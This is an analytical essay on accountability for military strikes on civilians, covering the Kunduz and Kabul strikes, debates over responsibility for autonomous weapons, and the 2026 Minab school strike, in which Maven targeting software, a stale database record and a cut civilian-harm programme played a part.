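Dozens of people knew where the Kunduz hospital was, but until 2:07 a.m. only the aircrew knew the exact coordinates of the place they were watching. According to the inquiry, nobody connected the two facts before the gunship fired. A crime of intent requires one person to have the relevant knowledge, so lawyers can't establish a guilty mind by combining the planner's knowledge of the hospital with the gunner's knowledge of the target.

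Each failure can also be a common mistake that seems minor on its own, even when the result is a destroyed hospital. Suppose six people check a proposed strike, and each misses one wrong target in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrong target in 15,625 gets past all six. But if the last five rely on the first person's description, their checks add nothing, and one wrong target in five gets through.

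A chain of failures explains the Kabul strike better than the Kunduz one. The Air Force inspector general found only honest errors in Kabul, whereas the Kunduz investigators found that an officer had deliberately exceeded his authority. Describing every failure as part of a chain can hide a decision like that officer's, so investigators have to examine each person's conduct separately before blaming the system.

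### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Suppose that software had controlled the gunship, and that it had received the coordinates, found an empty field, searched nearby for a walled compound with an arched gate, and selected the hospital. There would have been no crew member to say that the instructions were vague, and none whose awareness of the risk a court could examine.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known account of this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. For an autonomous weapon he considers three candidates:

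- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could make mistakes, and a system that learns may behave in ways they could not predict.
- The commander ordered the mission, but did not choose the particular target and may have had no way to foresee it.
- The machine made the selection, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He accepts that commanders can be responsible for weapons that sometimes miss, such as long-range artillery, but argues that a gap in responsibility appears when a machine's choices are so independent that blaming the commander for them would be unfair.

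Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied in 2013 that a person remains responsible even without controlling each engagement, because somebody decides where to send the weapon and for how long. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded city is culpable, much like one who fires an inaccurate rocket there. Developers and officials can also be held responsible for hiding defects or approving inadequate tests.

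Schmitt's reply works well for foreseeable failures. If tests show that a weapon mistakes hospitals for barracks in 5 per cent of cases, a commander who uses it near a hospital can't claim surprise. The reply works less well if the weapon passed reasonable tests and then failed in a way nobody expected. The commander is still responsible for explaining the decision, but may not deserve punishment. Sparrow treats that as a reason not to use the weapon. His critics can point out that the Kabul strike had much the same result even though people made every decision, so the gap in accountability is not unique to machines.

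Machines could widen the accountability gap. Each additional developer, data supplier and tester spreads the relevant knowledge across more people, and secrecy or complicated software may prevent investigators from finding the person who made the important choice. Machines could also make some errors less likely. After Kunduz, the military began loading the no-strike list into aircraft before take-off, and a similar list could block a weapon from firing on the sites it contains. That would protect a listed hospital but not an unlisted house like the one in Kabul.

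### The nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person can take the blame when an automated system fails. She compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, an operator can end up protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on operators who had to take over complicated automated systems in a crisis.

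An approval step can also expose an officer to blame for decisions that others made. He signs each strike, so his name is in the file, but others chose the software, set its error rate and decided how many targets he had to process. For example, the Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 gave the order that released the launcher, although others had designed the mode that made it fire at once.

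The nine cases support only part of Elish's argument. Armed forces often protect the operator as well as the system, as the navy did after shooting down the Iranian airliner and the Pentagon did after the Kabul strike. Even at Kunduz, where a general was among those disciplined, investigators had strong evidence against the people closest to the strike. Blaming operators is unfair if they lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the error, but not merely because they were last in the chain.

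### Making the state pay without proving fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to hold states accountable without having to find a guilty individual. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, which would leave nobody to convict under criminal law. She argues that the state using the weapon should still be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law, just as some businesses must pay for damage from dangerous activities even if they were careful.

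Liability without fault would go further than existing state responsibility. At present, a government can argue that it broke no rule because it tested the weapon properly, its commander acted reasonably and the malfunction was unforeseeable. Under liability without fault, it could not avoid paying by showing that it had taken care.

The amount a state pays for each wrongful death could affect whether it buys safer weapons. Suppose a $2 million improvement to a weapon would prevent 30 wrongful deaths. If the state pays families $6,000 per death, the improvement saves it $180,000. At $100,000 per death, it saves $3 million, which is more than the improvement costs. Larger payments would thus give the people who decide on the design, rather than the last operator, a reason to reduce errors.

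A ministry may care less about money than a company does, because taxpayers would pay the compensation. A rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians, and any state that has to pay for each recorded death has a reason not to record it. An independent body would have to establish what happened in each case, and the countries that use such weapons most would have to accept its authority. Deliberate or reckless attacks would still require criminal prosecution. The main advantage of liability is that a family would not have to wait for investigators to find a culprit who may not exist.

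### Punishment and learning

MSF's claim that weak punishments fail to deter is plausible for deliberate choices. An officer who expects a court martial for bypassing an approval rule has a reason to follow it. In New York, police officers fired less often after their department introduced a stricter rule and a board to review shootings, and in Afghanistan fear of an investigation seems to have made some commanders stricter than their orders required. But when a crew sincerely believes a hospital is something else, the threat of prison can only make them more likely to use a check that might show them the mistake.

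Punishment can also make errors harder to find. Amy Edmondson, an American organisational researcher, compared hospital nursing units in 1996 and found that some of the better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report mistakes. The study was small, but it shows why few reported errors can be a bad sign.

Aviation compromises between encouraging people to report mistakes and holding them accountable. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and a prompt report can spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. After serious accidents, the US Air Force keeps its safety investigation, in which investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, separate from the inquiry that gathers evidence for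 legal use.

A similar division would have suited Kunduz. The unconfirmed email and the unplotted coordinates were problems to report and fix, while the decision to call an offensive strike self-defence was a matter for a disciplinary or criminal court. The military retrained more than 9,000 people and loaded the list into aircraft. But the crew had also fitted what they saw to what they expected, and the published changes addressed the missing list much more directly than this confirmation bias. Six years later, Said was still recommending procedures to counter it.

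An inquiry without blame also depends on someone admitting an error. After the Kabul strike, Representative Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wondered whether the Pentagon would have told the truth "even in the absence of press reports", according to Roll Call (2021). McKenzie's early investigation suggests that it might have. But senior officers defended the strike for more than two weeks, and the surviving relatives, who had the strongest reason to correct them, had no formal part in the inquiry.

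## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still classified it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. By the time of the strike, the civilian harm programme that the Pentagon began after the Kabul strike had lost most of its staff.

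The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who were involved in it and spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published their account in September 2026 in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said they could share only limited information, and nobody outside the government can yet check their account against the documents.

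### The strike and the death toll

US officials said that American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 that morning. The provincial governor said that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Joseph Orenstein's legal analysis for Just Security.

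Amnesty International USA used video, satellite images and photographs of fragments to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran is not known to have. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawks that hit the building and its grounds, while Orenstein counts three missiles that hit the compound. Both counts may be right, because videos verified in Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) show smoke rising from other parts of the compound.

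The most detailed death toll comes from Minab's prosecutor, who put it at 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and one teacher's unborn child. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, whereas many accounts describe the victims as mostly girls.

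Other death tolls range from "more than 150" in Bloomberg's reporting to 175 in a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). AP's *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* gives "up to 168". Bloomberg counts at least 123 children and the letter 120, so the totals differ mainly in the number of adults. *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to the Minab strike and a second strike that day in the town of Lamerd. At least 22 of those people died in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's figure.

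Hengaw, a human rights group that monitors Iran, had a far lower count, with only 58 victims confirmed by name after three weeks of work, according to the unsigned website Iran Prism (2026). The website describes the gap as part of a pattern of official exaggeration. But a list of confirmed names is a minimum, and names were hard to confirm because Iran had shut down the internet, which also prevented Amnesty from speaking to victims' families. Most of the higher totals probably depend at least partly on figures from Iranian officials, so the exact number remains uncertain.

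### How the school stayed on the target list

Human Rights Watch found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound went up between February and September 2016. The school also got a separate entrance without a security post. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that the building work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

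Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, and one recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military database used for targeting. That database kept the old classification.

The ICRC's example of a bus that stops carrying soldiers involves the same kind of mistake, except that the Americans had years rather than hours to notice the change. Records of fixed sites become less reliable with age. If one military site in 100 passed to civilian use each year, about 96 of 1,000 records left unchecked for ten years would be wrong, and a planner could not tell which ones by reading them.

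In late February 2026, Pentagon officials were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site was one of the possible targets entered into the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

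A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, a sequence the military calls the kill chain. What each of them did with the Minab file is not public. If the later reviewers all relied on the database entry, none of them independently verified the target.

Speed had a military purpose, because a launcher destroyed early can't fire later. That reason is stronger for mobile launchers than for a compound that had been in the same place for years. A basic check was also possible within a short planning period. To use invented numbers, if examining a recent image took 15 minutes per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets by working 12.5 hours each. Some sites would need much longer, but a football pitch and play markings should have prompted someone to look more closely.

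### What Maven did

Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and uses AI to help staff choose targets and coordinate operations. The Pentagon made Maven central to its work in the year before Bloomberg's report. Palantir employees with high-level security clearances, some of them former senior military officials, work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the system running.

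In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Some of the work it sped up may have been clerical, but people who compile a list by hand have more chances to open a file and notice that it is old.

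The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If they took the absence of a warning to mean the data was current, they showed automation bias by relying on Maven for a check that nobody was doing.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the terms of the contract.

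Palantir could therefore be right about its legal duties even if its product contributed to the error. Software that displays a ten-year-old record the same way as one from last week can mislead users without breaching a contract. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed records this way, and poor training by the military could have caused the same misunderstanding.

| Question | What the available accounts report | What is still unknown |
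|---|---|---|
| How did the site enter Maven? | It still had its old military classification | Who proposed it, and when anyone had last checked it |
| Did Maven recommend it? | It emerged as a recommended first-day target | Whether AI ranked it or people did so with Maven's help |
| Did Maven miss a warning sign? | Some staff expected it to flag stale data | Whether it could have done so at the time |
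| Did people check the result? | The site went through the multi-stage process | What the approvers saw and how long they spent on it |

This evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. An outdated record can cause the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and military databases had not recorded the embassy's move to that site. For Minab, there is better evidence that software let staff assemble a long target list much faster, and that some of them wrongly thought the software was also checking the list. Both claims still come from unnamed officials.

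### How the civilian harm programme began

Before the Kabul strike, Congress had already required the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, to appoint a senior civilian official who would develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) describes what followed in an evaluation of the programme.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan on civilian harm in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike. The plan, which drew on nine earlier studies, appeared that August. It had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions that the department was to complete by the end of September 2025. The defence act for fiscal year 2023 required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the regional commands with expertise and analysis. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction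 3000.17, a department-wide policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

Two of the objectives concerned the kind of error that later occurred at Minab. One was to give targeting staff better knowledge of a target's civilian surroundings. The other was to reduce misidentification and cognitive bias, partly through "red teams", which independently challenge a plan and its assumptions.

Before a strike, the programme's specialists could map the civilian surroundings, assess who might be present and suggest ways to attack with less risk to civilians. The rules didn't require this review, but officials told Bloomberg that it had become routine in recent years, so for a time practice was stricter than the written rules. As with the extra caution in Afghanistan, the practice depended on the leadership's support, and commanders could abandon it without breaking a rule.

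### The inspector general's evaluation

The inspector general published the evaluation on 13 May 2026, but its fieldwork had ended in September 2025, five months before the war, so it does not cover the Minab strike. It is still the best public evidence of the programme's state before the strike, because the evaluators collected documents from across the department and the officials responsible had a chance to respond.

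By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the evaluation gives both figures) and partly completed the rest. It had hired specialists, revised its doctrine and opened the centre. But the programme already had serious weaknesses. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials didn't assign each action to an office until December 2024, and even then it assigned some to groups as broad as "combatant commands". Users who tested a new database of civilian harm reports found it unusable.

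That February the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, and in June it proposed a budget that cut funding and eliminated positions.

By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the February 2025 proposals, but the department had cut back its civilian harm work without waiting for one. The steering committee stopped meeting, the army stopped paying for the database and for red team instructors, and specialists left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might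 soon change. By the original deadline, the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives.

The policy remained in force throughout. Officials inferred from the proposals and budgets what their superiors wanted and acted on it before anyone changed the written rules. The evidence that enforced practice moved away from the written rule is unusually clear, because the inspector general could date both the proposals and the withdrawal of staff.

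Officials from the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, and from the regional commands told the evaluators that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also gave military reasons for keeping the programme, saying that a strike on the wrong building wastes a munition and takes staff away from their usual work to deal with the consequences.

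The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with both laws. It would cover the people and tools the department needed and the risks it was accepting. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partly agreed but said a plan was unnecessary. In a December 2025 letter, he argued that the department had satisfied one law by appointing the senior official and was satisfying the other because the centre still had full-time staff. He expected a review of the centre by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year.

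The inspector general answered that the laws also assign specific tasks, such as keeping uniform records and sharing lessons, and marked the recommendation as unresolved. The inspector general's reading seems more natural, because under Colby's the department could comply by appointing an official to oversee the policy even if almost nobody remained to carry it out. The Joint Staff said the department already complied with federal law and disputed several of the findings, but the inspector general said it had offered no additional evidence for its objections.

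### One specialist at Central Command

Bloomberg's sources said Hegseth's changes cut several civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and reduced Central Command's team from ten to one. The letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow cites a similar fall at Central Command and says the centre shrank from more than 30 people to seven. The inspector general's evaluation confirms the loss of staff but gives no such totals.

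The officials said no member of a civilian harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this to the shortage of staff and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Because of that decision, restoring the nine lost positions might not have been enough to ensure a review. The officials also said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

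At an hour per target, one specialist would have needed 1,000 hours to review the first day's targets, and a team of ten would have needed 100 hours each. Even the old team might therefore have had to choose which sites to examine. A compound with a school inside its original boundary would have been a sensible choice, but only if the team had a map that showed the school. The school operated openly, so anyone who looked for this information could have found it.

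Software now does some of this checking. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike. The new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The source said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or how serious they were.

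A tool like this could help because it can check 1,000 files, including the routine ones, with no loss of thoroughness. It could find a conflict between an old classification and a recent image, but it could find the 2019 note only if someone connected the system that held it. If staff assumed Maven was checking the data when it wasn't, they may trust it even more now that it is.

### The unpublished inquiry

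Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame. On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

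Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a full investigation in March. Lawfare reports that the general leading it is outside the chain of command of those involved. An unnamed official told NPR that its purpose was to determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened" and to confirm that the dead were civilians. Having an outside general gives the inquiry some independence, but Cooper ordered it, and his own command carried out the strike.

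Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If intelligence was the main problem, that review may be the most important part of the inquiry.

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were no updates. The sources said nobody had made a final decision on timing, so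 the elections may not have been the only reason for the delay.

No report had been published by the end of the elections. The cause of the strike was still unpublished on 22 November, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had announced no discipline. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks, although it punished nobody.

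Mark Esper, defense secretary during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. The government can have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret during a war, such as protecting intelligence sources or the location of launch crews, but those reasons don't explain why it can't acknowledge whose missiles hit the school.

### The UN mission's finding

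On 17 September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and Lamerd. The mission named the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes on the day of the strike, the Tehran Times reported.

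The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg, "The United States does not target civilians," and cited the continuing investigation. Central Command denied carrying out the Lamerd strike and blamed Iran, though weapons experts consulted by the BBC thought the damage looked more like that from an American missile.

The mission found a failure to verify. It did not accuse the United States of deliberately targeting schoolchildren, so the official's statement doesn't answer its finding. A better objection is that the attack may not count as indiscriminate, because the planners seem to have aimed the missiles precisely at a building they believed was military. On that view, the strike was a mistake about the target, and the mission's finding would depend on how much the planners disregarded the risk that their information was out of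 date.

The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because carelessness alone is not enough for a war crime. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew about the changes, but no public evidence shows that the people who approved the strike had seen the note. A charge of recklessness would be much stronger if they knew they were relying on an old, unchecked file and went ahead anyway. The Pentagon's report may show whether they knew.

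"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission's 18-page report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it as evidence. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but the court could then also examine Iran's own conduct there.

A breach of the duty to take precautions is easier to establish, because it doesn't require a guilty individual. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes Orenstein's conclusion that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence violated Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. He emphasises that nothing prevented American forces from observing the area. The United States accepts the basic duty as customary law, so to defend the strike it would have to show that checking was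 impracticable or that someone made a reasonable check and was misled. Bloomberg's account makes both defences difficult, but the officials have not revealed what the approvers did.

Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch argued in *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) that reliance on outdated information would suggest the safeguards had broken down. It called for a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role in choosing targets.

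### Pressure from Congress

On 12 March, 121 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth demanding answers about civilian casualties in the war. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings on Minab, but it did not do so. Lawmakers wrote again on 8 October, after a strike near a wedding in Kuhestak killed five civilians. That strike may have had a different cause from the one in Minab. The Washington Post reported that one of six weapons aimed at a nearby communications complex had missed. Checking the target list would not have prevented that.

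Members of Congress also had trouble visiting Central Command's region. In early March Hegseth ordered that delegations there could receive Pentagon support only with his personal approval, according to the summary of The Atlantic's article. The Pentagon turned down requests from Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who wanted to visit the Al Udeid base in Qatar, and from the Republican senator Joni Ernst.

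The House committee's draft of the annual defence act would require the Pentagon to submit its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could therefore postpone the deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Congress had not finished the act by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

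Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, tried to impeach Hegseth. One of his eight articles accused Hegseth of dismantling the safeguards for civilians that Congress had required, and linked this to the school strike. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to committee, which in effect killed it. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral, CBS News reported in *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*.

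At a press conference that day, Hegseth called the charges "partisan policy disagreements". He said he stood behind every operation named in the resolution and "would do it again tomorrow", according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). The vote didn't settle whether the cuts contributed to the strike. The resolution covered many other matters, including the legality of the whole war, and many Republicans who were frustrated with Hegseth did not think his conduct justified impeachment.

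Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections and promised to investigate the Pentagon starting in January 2027. As the majority, they will be able to subpoena the inquiry's report, the Maven records and the 2019 note. The administration can challenge the subpoenas in court, and a committee that obtains classified records may not be able to publish them.
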